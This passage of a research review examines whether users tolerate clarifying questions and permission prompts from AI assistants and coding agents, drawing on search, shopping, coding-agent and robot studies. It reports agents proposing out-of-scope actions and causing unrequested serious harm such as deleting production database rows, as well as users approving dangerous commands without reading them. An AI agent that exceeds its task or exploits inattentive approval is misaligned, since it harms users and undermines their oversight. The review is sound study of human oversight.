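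After refining, the version with questions kept a clear lead only with GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the three models Tix used. All three are now old, and newer models may ask better questions or write better first drafts, so the size of the preference could be quite different today.

People's opinions of the questions were more favourable than the results of the document comparison. In the exit survey, 84% said they would be willing to answer follow-up questions, and 74% said the questions had made them think about their request in new ways. But the statement about willingness was hard to disagree with, because it included the condition that answering "led to better results". Only 59% disagreed with a separate statement that it was annoying to have to answer questions after already explaining what they wanted, so a large minority was either annoyed or neutral.

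The survey also missed everyone who quit before the end, which happened in 14 of the 89 requests people submitted (16%). Some of them left on later screens, and there was no website without questions for comparison, so the questions drove users away in at most 16% of cases. If these were 14 different people who all left out of annoyance, counting them would lower the share who disagreed that the questions were annoying from 59% to about 48%.

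*Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (Tix, 2024), the dissertation that includes this study, also describes a pilot with eight people. They used an earlier version of the website while Tix watched in person or over a video call. They gave the documents produced with and without questions almost identical ratings. Participants complained that the version with questions stuck too closely to their own words, while the other version offered ideas they hadn't thought of. But they said they enjoyed the questions, some typed answers several paragraphs long, and two wanted to go through the whole process again. Some of this may have been politeness, since Tix was watching.

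They had no patience for questions about details they could fill in later, such as the name of their organisation. They preferred questions that made them think, and Tix rewrote the prompts for the main study to match. But deference can also require dull questions. The coding agent's question about the server copies is dull, but a wrong deletion is harder to correct than a blank in a letter. If developers drop the questions that feel like form-filling, they could lose some of the useful ones.

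### Good and bad questions in search

A search engine can show a clarifying question in a panel above the results, and users can ignore it by scrolling past or typing a new query. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues used a panel like this to study the effects of bad questions. They recruited 89 people to gather information on one or more of four topics. Some participants saw only search results, and the others also saw questions with up to five clickable answers.

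The researchers wrote good, middling and bad questions for each topic. For someone planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, a good question was which Bellevue they meant, with the one in Washington among the options. A bad one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. Participants clicked an answer on 63% of the good questions, 66% of the middling ones and 26% of the bad ones. Answering bad questions may have done some harm, because the software added the chosen answer to the search query.

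Average satisfaction was 3.33 out of five when people saw no questions, 3.00 when they saw only bad ones and 3.65 when they saw only good ones. In the last two conditions, the question panel stayed hidden when it had no question of the right quality to show. When the panel appeared on every search regardless of question quality, even sessions that included good questions averaged 3.32, about the same as having no questions. Zou and colleagues don't mark any of these satisfaction differences as statistically significant, and the groups were small. If the pattern is real, users are more satisfied with an assistant that asks selectively than with one that asks by default.

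The order of the questions may matter too. Satisfaction averaged 2.97 in sessions where one bad question came before another, 3.04 where a bad question came before a good one, and 3.28 where a good question came before a bad one. A good question may help a little after a bad start, but not enough to bring satisfaction back to the level without questions. These categories overlap, because a session with several questions could belong to more than one. Participants were also more likely to engage with the first question they saw than with later ones, so an assistant that opens with a bad question may waste the moment when the user is most willing to answer.

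Participants' search speed followed a different pattern from their satisfaction. They found about 1.7 correct results per minute without questions, 2.0 with only good questions (although their sessions were longer), and 1.9 with only bad questions. Those who saw only bad questions were nevertheless the least satisfied in that comparison. The difference in speed may be noise, but a developer who tracked only satisfaction would have concluded that the bad questions were hurting people's searches, and the data on correct results show no sign of that.

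*Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined what makes a clarifying question useful. It analysed two sets of questions derived from Microsoft's search engine Bing, which people had labelled good, fair or bad. Questions like "What would you like to know about this topic?" were labelled good 94% of the time in one set and 75% in the other, while "Who are you shopping for?" was labelled good only 57% of the time. In one of the sets, 85% of questions shown with five suggested answers were labelled good, compared with 65% of those shown with two. Questions helped most with short and ambiguous queries, which makes sense if the search engine is more likely to misinterpret them.

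Some of these comparisons are based on very few cases. The question "What are you trying to do?" got no good labels in one set and only good labels in the other. The labels are also judgements of usefulness, so we can't infer from them whether a person in a hurry would have stopped to answer.

### More questions, better results and lower satisfaction

The strongest support for the premise comes from a shopping study, *Ask or Recommend*, by Ma, Zou and colleagues. They had 196 students and staff from two universities chat in pairs, with one person playing a customer with a product in mind and the other a shopping assistant who could search Amazon, ask questions and recommend products. Across 904 conversations, more clarifying questions were associated with more relevant products but lower satisfaction. If the questions caused both, they made users less satisfied even while helping them find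 more relevant products.

However, the researchers didn't control how many questions the assistants asked. A customer who wants something unusual or struggles to describe it will probably get more questions, and may also be less satisfied for reasons unrelated to the questions. Ma and colleagues found that conversations took longer when customers' needs were more complex, and that a smaller share of recommendations was relevant in long conversations. It is quite possible that difficult requests caused both the questions and the low ratings.

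Waiting may also explain part of the result. The assistants were people, and the longer they took to come up with a question, the less satisfied the customers were. Software can usually ask at once, which would avoid some of this annoyance, but customers would still need time to answer.

Conversations went better when the assistant asked questions early. When it asked a question in response to a greeting, customers found their product 95% of the time and gave an average rating of 4.84 out of five. When it asked after they had already answered a question or commented on a recommendation, the figures were 67% and 4.17. Ma and colleagues conclude that assistants should ask early, but assistants may ask late questions because the search is already going badly. Late questions also made up less than 1% of the assistants' responses at that stage.

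### Whether paid participants can be impatient

Most of these studies were poorly suited to finding the impatient users that the premise is about. Zheng and colleagues paid participants £3 for a session that typically took 17 minutes. Answering questions was part of the job, and participants gained nothing by leaving. Someone shopping for a lock during a lunch break can close the chat and use another assistant, or choose one without help.

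The studies probably also screened out some of the less patient users. Zheng and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 200 earlier studies with an approval rate above 99%. Zou and colleagues removed anyone who read the task description in under ten seconds. Ma and colleagues excluded incomplete conversations, so a customer who gave up in irritation would not appear in their results. These are sensible ways to get clean data, but they remove some of the behaviour that the premise predicts.

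The questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment were also better than usual. GPT-5 wrote 54 candidates, and two researchers rated them and kept the best of every three. The chosen questions covered only details the brief had left open, so participants never had to repeat themselves. A commercial assistant has to write its questions on the spot and will sometimes ask for a detail the user has already given. The wait was also the same for both groups, who watched about ten seconds of simulated searching before the reply appeared.

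Tix's main study comes closer to ordinary use. Tix recruited people through Facebook ads, a Reddit forum where people exchange surveys, and two university classes, one of which offered extra credit. Apart from the students offered extra credit, most participants could quit without losing anything. The 16% quit rate is therefore more informative than the satisfaction of paid participants, although we can't tell how many people quit because of the questions.

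Records from search engines that people use every day would be better evidence. Zou and colleagues describe a large study of Bing by Zamani and colleagues, which examined what kinds of queries, questions and suggested answers led people to engage with the clarifying question panel. But a low click rate doesn't necessarily show impatience, because a user who ignores the panel may be annoyed, may not have noticed it, or may have found the right result just below it. The same question would be harder to ignore on a voice assistant, where the user has to answer it, repeat the request or give up. It could get more answers than a panel but also drive more people away.

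A company could directly measure the penalty for asking questions by turning them off for a random group of users, then comparing how many people in each group abandon their task and how many still use the product a month later. A month would also give users time to discover some of the wrong guesses. None of the studies above made this comparison, so they give some evidence of what people say they like, but little evidence of whether people leave.

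They also tested only questions that help the person answering. The lock was for the participant's own door, and the participant had asked for the letter. People who happily answer such questions may be much less patient with one that mainly protects a colleague's work.

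## How people respond when an agent stops during a task

A question asked before the work starts usually takes a moment to answer. An agent that stops halfway through a task can leave it unfinished until the user comes back, and it may stop dozens of times a day. People's reactions depend on whether the agent is asking for clarification or permission. Developers say they want a coding agent to ask when their instructions are unclear, but they approve nearly every request for permission, often without reading it closely.

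### When developers want a question

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents when they would want an agent to pause and check in. Some 57% picked ambiguous instructions, and 65% picked changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. The 57% are in effect asking for clarifying questions. The 65% want something closer to a permission request, but only for such changes, whereas Claude Code, when set to manual approval, asks permission before each action.

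These developers weren't committing to anything when they picked a moment. Most requests are ambiguous in some way, and we can't tell from the answers how many questions a day they would tolerate.

The most common reasons the developers gave for stepping in while an agent was working were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. Among those who had corrected a misunderstanding, 66% wanted the agent to pause over ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Perhaps people become more willing to answer questions after seeing an agent guess wrong. Or developers who write vague instructions may be misunderstood more often and know that they need to be asked.

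Wu and colleagues recruited participants in August and September 2026 through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. They received 583 submissions and kept 203. They first removed 122 that were incomplete, were duplicates or failed other checks, then 251 from social media that took under 13 minutes. They then removed seven that looked suspicious when they read them, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

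The 57% may be too high for everyone who has tried a coding agent. Developers who had given up on agents weren't eligible for the survey. Strict screening makes sense when bots can fill in surveys, but it removes developers who rush through questionnaires, who may also have little patience for an agent's questions.

### What a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that across 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex. People also interrupted it more often, but their interruptions increased more slowly than its questions.

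Accounts of Anthropic's study disagree about one result. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the agent asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest ones, which is the comparison the study's main text makes. Kostov's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reposts a list of findings that says the agent asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it on the most complex tasks. Both claims may be true, since the main text also reports that the agent asked more often than people interrupted, though it doesn't say twice as often.

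Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for a sample of these stops. The last column below classifies the stops as questions, permission requests or help requests, categories that Anthropic doesn't use.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Closest kind of stop |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Clarifying question |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Help request |
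| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Clarifying question |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | Help request |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission request |

On this reading, about half of the stops were clarifying questions and a third were help requests. The last row probably covers only approvals the model chose to seek, since it would surely be much larger if it included the automatic prompts that appear before each command. The shares are rough because privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the sessions to check how the stops were sorted.

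People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The agent could have avoided some of these interruptions by asking first, but only if it had noticed that it was missing something. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Annoyance at questions isn't among the common reasons, but we wouldn't expect it to be, because users don't need to interrupt an agent that has already stopped to ask.

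It makes sense for an agent to ask more questions on harder tasks if a wrong guess there is more likely or would have worse consequences. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as its planning mode may affect the counts. The records also don't show whether people welcomed the questions.

### Approving more and interrupting more

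People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

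That could be right, but the figures compare heavy users with light ones as well as experienced users with new ones. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. Manual approval was also the default at the time of the study, so some of the change may just reflect users eventually changing the setting.

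The Decoder points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without interrupting. We also can't tell from the averages whether the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who keep watch. Wu and colleagues looked for this kind of compensation in their survey and found no sign of it. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't report using more safeguards, and they were more likely to approve an agent's requests without close review. In the same survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but it is unclear whether these are the developers who pay less attention to permission requests.

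### Nearly every command, but not every plan

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts about individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making automatic approval the default on most of its plans, so it had a reason to make manual review look ineffective. It argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex, but the rate alone is weak evidence of this. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless and useful, a user who reads every one carefully will also approve 97.

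The comparison with plans is more informative because it shows that users of the same product do sometimes refuse. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can disagree with it without decoding a command. They also see it before the work starts, when a refusal wastes little and usually just leads to a better plan. A plan resembles a clarifying question in that it shows users one interpretation of their request and lets them correct it.

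Still, people may reject more plans because plans give them more to object to. Someone who dislikes one step out of ten can reject the whole plan, but if each step had its own prompt, they would reject only one of the ten. Users who switch on a planning mode have also chosen to look at plans. To find out whether people are reading the prompts about commands, we need to know how often they stop a bad command.

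### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run even if the tester approved.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, which suggests most of them weren't especially hard to recognise. Testers who saw the command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

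Habituation could explain this drop. As people answer one harmless prompt after another, they learn that the next is probably harmless too and stop checking. But each session contained only one planted command, so the figures compare different testers rather than the same tester at different times. A tester who had got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

Habituation during the session also can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have brought the habit from their own work, or they may never have thought of the prompts as something to read.

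The testers also had little reason to care, because they were working in a test environment and a deleted database would not have been their problem. A developer at work might be more careful. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the 13.6% shouldn't be read as the rate at which developers catch dangerous commands at work.

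Anthropic's data from real use suggest that the problem isn't limited to paid testers. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Most sessions are never flagged, so these percentages don't measure how common such harm is overall. The difference between the two modes may also reflect the kinds of work people use them for. Still, some users with manual approval switched on failed to stop serious damage to real systems.

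Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests wear people out and do not lead to safe behaviour. He is more doubtful about Anthropic's claim to have largely solved the problem of malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads, and wants independent confirmation. Independent researchers could also usefully repeat the planted-command study, preferably with developers working on their own code.

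### Why careful people approve without reading

Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues asked their respondents how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

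The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes every developer who often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For any single type, the share of all respondents who did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can also be reasonable. However, the developers reported their own behavior, so they might underestimate how often they approve actions without close review.

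Developers don't seem to skip close review because they are unaware of the risks. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could hurt people or stop operations, also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Warning developers about the risks might therefore do little to make them review actions more closely.

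Part of the explanation may be that the prompts are hard to judge. Users can compare code with the previous version, but they have to understand a command before it runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents working with files, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 of the reports. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, in some cases because users had switched off the prompts.

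People do better with prompts they can understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the tasks it was given. One group of 34 had to allow or deny every action, each described in plain language with the data, recipient or amount involved.

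This group approved 40% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked the rest. Their decisions seemed to depend on the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it read recent bank transactions and seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Many users would be happy to have somebody call the airport, so some of these approvals probably weren't mistakes. Without the airport call, the approval rate falls to 32%.

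Yan's participants blocked 60% of the actions, far better than the 13.6% of dangerous commands stopped in the planted-command study, but the two studies differ in several ways. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of them out of scope, so they had little time to get used to saying yes. The prompts also involved actions that anyone can understand, such as reading a bank statement. We can't tell which difference mattered most, but it would be too pessimistic to conclude from the planted-command study that people can't review what an agent does.

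### What an interruption takes

In Yan's study, people who had to answer all 18 prompts spent an average of 142 seconds on them, or about 8 seconds each. At that rate, a hundred prompts would take 13 minutes. This is probably an underestimate for a programmer. Yan's participants had nothing else to do, but a programmer who is interrupted while debugging something else also has to remember where they were.

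We can put this figure into the earlier rule for when a question is worth asking. Suppose one command in a thousand would waste ten hours of work. A user who catches 90% of such commands saves an average of 32 seconds per prompt, a net gain of 12 seconds if reading each prompt properly takes 20. A user who clicks through in 8 seconds and catches 13.6%, like the testers, saves an average of 5 seconds per prompt, a net loss of 3.

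With these invented odds, and counting only the user's own time, the best choice is to read the prompts, the next best is to switch them off, and the worst is to click through without reading them. But if only one command in ten thousand is that harmful, reading a prompt carefully wastes time, because it takes 20 seconds and saves about 3. An agent can improve the odds by asking only about actions that could do real damage, as many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted. This might remove most prompts, because Anthropic estimated in its February study that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible.

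Frequent interruptions may also make people less careful elsewhere. Half of the developers in the survey admitted they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions mentally demanding were somewhat more likely to say this. The correlation is weak (0.22), and developers under pressure may both resent interruptions and skimp on reviews.

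When the agent has been working for a long time, the delay may matter more than the interruption. Half of Claude Code's turns ended within about 45 seconds, so the user was probably still at the keyboard. Around the start of 2026, the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. If a question arrives 20 minutes into such a turn, a user who has left for a meeting isn't interrupted, but they may return to find that the agent has made no progress since asking. An agent can avoid much of this delay by asking the questions it can foresee before it starts and working on other parts of the job while it waits.

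Even so, people don't always want to make all their decisions at once. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points along the way instead of only at the end. By then, an early mistake may have spoiled every later step.

### Updates that need no answer

An agent can also report its progress without stopping. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested this with 45 people from a car company, who sat in a mock-up of a car and gave a voice assistant tasks such as finding a contact's address and planning a route with a charging stop. Each task took 26 or 45 seconds. In half of the tasks the assistant stayed silent until it had finished, and in the other half it reported each step, such as finding Lukas Bergheim in the driver's contacts.

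The tasks took equally long either way, but participants rated the assistant about 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale when it reported its progress. They also trusted it slightly more. They reported a slightly lower workload, mostly because they were less frustrated, although the researchers had expected the extra speech to be more demanding, especially while participants were also doing a simulated driving task. At least in this setting, people weren't bothered simply because an assistant spoke up during a task.

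In interviews afterwards, participants wanted the assistant to ask when a request was ambiguous. Most wanted it to check before consequential actions, such as those involving contacts or emails. They were less interested in being asked about small decisions. One said that for a stop at McDonald's, the assistant should just choose the faster option. Another wanted it to remember earlier answers and ask fewer questions next time. The interviewers had asked participants whether the system should notify them when it was uncertain or decide for itself, which may have encouraged them to say they wanted to hear from it. Participants disagreed about whether they would want updates while listening to music or talking to a passenger.

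A progress report can replace some clarifying questions. The coding agent could say that it is cleaning up only the local branches and leaving the server copies alone, then carry on. The programmer would need to reply only if they wanted the server copies cleaned up too. This protects users only if they notice a wrong assumption in time. The car study can't show whether they would, because its assistant was scripted to always find the right contact. The experiment on everyday decisions suggested that people may even check less once an assistant seems to have understood them.

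### The stops people switch off

People's settings are a better guide to what they resent than their opinions are, because changing a setting takes some effort and has consequences. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. About a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Under the first premise, these users are penalising the agent for asking.

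The 62% includes some sensible choices. A programmer who lets the agent list the files in a folder without asking hasn't rejected oversight, and may read the next prompt more carefully. The quarter of sessions with no checks is a better measure of people who are tired of being asked, though even some of those may be experiments on a disposable machine, where there is nothing to damage.

Users who approve an agent's requests may still want to be asked. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and they conclude that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. A user who quickly approves fifty requests might just be tired, so an agent that learned from those approvals to stop asking could be wrong about what the user wants.

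People may want to keep control over a decision even if they don't use it well. Another group of 35 participants in Yan's study could set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could tell the assistant never to act, to act without asking, or to ask first, and they chose "ask first" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant then asked about actions outside its task, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% in the group that had to answer every prompt. The comparison is imperfect because these participants saw only the actions they had asked to see, and Yan added some of the participants after the initial random assignment. But it suggests that people who insist on being asked can still approve many actions outside the task.

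People seem to resent mostly the frequent requests to approve routine commands and questions about choices they consider trivial. They say they want the agent to ask when it may have misunderstood them and before it does something serious, and they do push back when it shows them a plan. But they answer ordinary permission prompts without much thought, including the occasional dangerous one that looks like all the others.

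This supports the premise that users penalise coding agents for requesting permission the way they do now. The evidence on clarifying questions points the other way, but it is mostly about what people say they want. A better test would be to give users a button that turns off clarifying questions, then count how many press it and how many later turn the questions back on.

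## Whether findings about robots that ask for help carry over to assistants

Robots that travel around buildings and streets often need a person to press a lift button or move a chair. Researchers have studied how people react to such requests, including people who are busy or have nothing to gain from helping. Studies of assistants provide little evidence about either group. But most of the robots asked for help rather than clarification, and many approached strangers, so the results may not apply to an agent that asks its own user about server branches.

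### Asking for a hand

Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016), in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, tested how a robot should word its request for help. They showed 364 people from university mailing lists a 90-second video of a robot guiding a visitor to a laboratory. The robot can't operate the lift, so it asks the visitor to press the buttons. In some versions it also says that it can't quite reach them and that it's a good thing the visitor is there. People who saw these versions liked the robot more and were slightly more willing to use it (4.57 against 4.26 out of seven). Their trust in it did not differ significantly.

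Admitting a limitation didn't seem to put people off. But the robot asked for help in every version, so the experiment can't show whether asking for help does. The robot also flattered the visitor while admitting its limitation, and the viewers didn't have to press anything themselves.

In *VADER*, Ahn, Gonzalez Arenas and colleagues (2024) compared a robot that asks for help with one that doesn't. They sent a robot to clear a table in an office kitchen and put two chairs in its way. One version asked a person nearby for help, and the other gave up. Nineteen volunteers met both versions and rated each on eight statements. Ratings of trust didn't differ significantly, and Ahn and colleagues conclude that people didn't see the robot as incompetent for asking.

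This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. None of the questionnaire's statements was directly about competence, and a sample of 19 can reveal only large differences. Participants also gave the two versions similar ratings for succeeding at the task, although only the version that asked for help finished it, so the questionnaire could easily have missed a difference in perceived competence too. The version that asked for help took more than 15 minutes, mostly because it was waiting for its language model, while the one that gave up took 5. Some participants may have liked being asked but disliked the wait.

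### Passers-by and busy colleagues

*Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch, 2024) describes a virtual reality experiment in which 24 people met a delivery robot on a street. The robot needed them to step aside, press a traffic light button or push it when it was stuck. It asked for help aloud, showed a sad face or projected a game onto the pavement. In one game, participants chased Pac-Man's ghosts by pushing the robot forward.

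The spoken request was the clearest, but participants rated it the least polite, and 16 complained that it was rude. Several felt the robot was ordering them around. The sad face made the robot seem less competent and made a few people feel manipulated. Participants were more willing to help when the robot used the game than when it spoke, especially if they had to push the robot.

People helped the robot with 209 of its 216 requests. But they had come to a laboratory to try out encounters with a robot, and they had no other commitments at the time.

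People with other work to do were much less helpful. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021), 140 people played an IT administrator in a virtual office, often under a time limit. A mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. They led it there 29% of the time, clicked "Can't Help" 21% and ignored it 45%.

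The researchers fitted a model in which the probability of helping is

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)), with *f* = *h* − 0.05 − 5.90*b* − 8.60*b*ρ

Here *b* is how busy the person is, measured as the shortest time their task could take divided by the time they have. The frequency ρ is the share of recent encounters in which the robot asked for help, and *h* is the person's own helpfulness, which averages zero. The model gives these probabilities for a person of average helpfulness:

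| | Robot asks at one encounter in five | Robot asks at every encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Free time | 49% | 49% |
| Barely enough time to help and finish the task | 24% | 11% |
| Barely enough time to finish the task | 7% | 1% |

Frequent requests made busy people less willing to help but made no difference to people with free time. Individuals also differed widely. In their free time, a person one standard deviation less helpful than average would help about 8% of the time, compared with about 92% for a person one standard deviation more helpful than average. The fitted curves smooth over some irregularities in the data, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

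In a second experiment with 100 people, one robot learned how helpful each person was and also considered how busy they were. People refused or ignored about 3.9 of its requests per session, compared with 6.4 and 6.9 for robots that considered only one of these factors. The robot that considered both asked less often but received at least as much help.

A survey about the CoBots, mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University that carry objects and messages but have no arms, found similar preferences. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) asked 50 people to imagine that a CoBot had come to their office for help with the lift. Respondents were less willing to help if they were in a meeting, if the robot had asked them recently, or if it had asked them often that week.

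They also minded unnecessary requests. 69% said they would help again within eight hours if nobody else was at the lift when they arrived, but only 47% would if someone there could have helped instead. These answers are predictions about an imagined robot, but the results from the virtual office suggest that people are right about the effect of being busy.

### A robot that asks which bowl

Some robots ask for help with a task that is already clear, such as getting a lift button pressed. Others ask what the person wants, and their questions are much closer to those of a coding agent. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Ren and colleagues call the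 robot's question asking for help, but asking which bowl the person means is a clarifying question.

KnowNo has the language model write up to four possible next actions as a multiple-choice question, with "an option not listed here" added as a fifth, and give each option a probability. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so the researchers check them against 400 example situations in which they know the right answer. The score for each example is one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.

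To get the plan right at least 85% of the time, KnowNo sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st (401 × 0.85, rounded up). If that score is 0.9, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 10%. It acts if one option remains and asks the person to choose if several do. For example, if the plastic bowl had a probability of 55% and the metal one 35% (invented numbers), the robot would keep both and ask.

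This technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the right option is among those kept at least 85% of the time, on average, even if the model's probabilities are poor. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold to be 99% confident of reaching the target with any one set of examples. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by the lowest probability the model gave the right answer at any step. The guarantee requires that new situations resemble the examples and that the person always answers correctly.

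Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots and compared it with a simpler method, which keeps the most probable options until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. In one task, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

| | Never asks | Simpler method | KnowNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food: tasks completed | 38% | 72% | 74% |
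| Sorting food: steps with a question | 0% | 72% | 58% |
| Kitchen: tasks completed | 51% | 75% | 76% |
| Kitchen: tasks with a question | 0% | 81% | 67% |

For every 100 kitchen tasks, KnowNo asked 67 questions and completed about 25 more tasks than the robot that never asked. So roughly 42 of the questions made no difference to whether the robot succeeded. The researchers measured only how often the robot asked and how well it did, so the experiments don't show how a person would feel about those 42 questions.

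KnowNo also treats all mistakes alike. It decides whether to ask based on how plausible the options are, so it can't give more weight to a fire in the microwave than to a block on the wrong side of a bowl. A developer who wanted fewer questions could accept a lower success rate, which raises the probability an option needs to stay under consideration. At a cut-off of 40%, the robot in the bowl example would rule out the metal bowl and put the plastic one in the microwave without asking. If the model had the two probabilities reversed, the robot would microwave the metal one. The later robot method PACT does weigh the burden of a question against the harm from an error.

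KnowNo connects the two fields because its language model, like an assistant's, has to choose between acting and asking. It supports the idea that a machine can raise its success rate by asking when it is unsure. To predict whether people will tolerate the questions, we have to return to the studies of help requests and consider how an assistant's situation differs from a robot's.

### Who is asked, and who benefits

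Users should be more willing to answer an assistant's questions than passers-by are to help a delivery robot. Users have a reason to care about the tasks they set and may be the only people who know the answers, whereas a passer-by has no reason to care whether the robot arrives on time. The studies of assistants offer limited support for this expectation, since most people in them were happy to answer a few questions about their own lock or letter.

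In Cameron and colleagues' video, the visitor needs the lift to reach the laboratory, so pressing the button for the robot helps them too. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through a Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes a CoBot and a visitor who help each other. Both arrangements resemble an assistant and its user more than a stranger pushing a stuck robot does.

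But a user may also expect more of the machine. Someone who delegates a task to save effort might resent a question that a stranger would readily answer. One participant in the virtual office thought the mail robot should be smart enough to know the building's layout. A programmer could have the same complaint about an agent that asks where the tests are.

When an assistant's question mainly protects a colleague, the user is in much the same position as the administrator who leads a mail robot to its room, because both are asked to help with something that mainly benefits someone else. The low rate of help in the virtual office is a reason to expect users to be impatient with such questions, but the assistant studies didn't test questions of this kind.

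### Stuck, or only unsure

Users will probably be less tolerant of an assistant's clarifying questions than of a robot's requests for help, because the need to ask is harder to see. A robot without arms clearly can't press a lift button. But a coding agent that is unsure which branches to delete could guess, and when it asks, the user never sees the mistake that the question may have prevented.

It also limits what we can learn from the VADER study, where the robot's only alternative to asking was to give up. People are better off with a robot that asks and then clears the table than with one that abandons the job, but an assistant that doesn't ask can still guess, often correctly.

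People in the CoBot survey minded unnecessary requests, and users of assistants also complained about questions on minor details. The survey of developers suggested that users may be more patient after seeing an agent guess wrong.

An agent could show that its question is necessary. In the CoBot survey, 80% of people said they would be more likely to leave their office to help if the robot had already looked for someone at the lift. Similarly, the coding agent could say that it has searched the project's history and found nothing about the server copies. The assistant studies didn't test this, but it would be easy to try.

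The robot findings should apply best when a coding agent can't continue, for example because a login fails, but Anthropic's records don't show how users feel about those stops.

### Pressing a button and stating a preference

In the virtual street, six of the 24 participants said they were less willing to help when they had to physically push the robot. Most clarifying questions take only a few seconds of typing, which should make people more willing to answer. However, a question about branches may require them to remember what a colleague said last month, which takes more thought than pressing a lift button.

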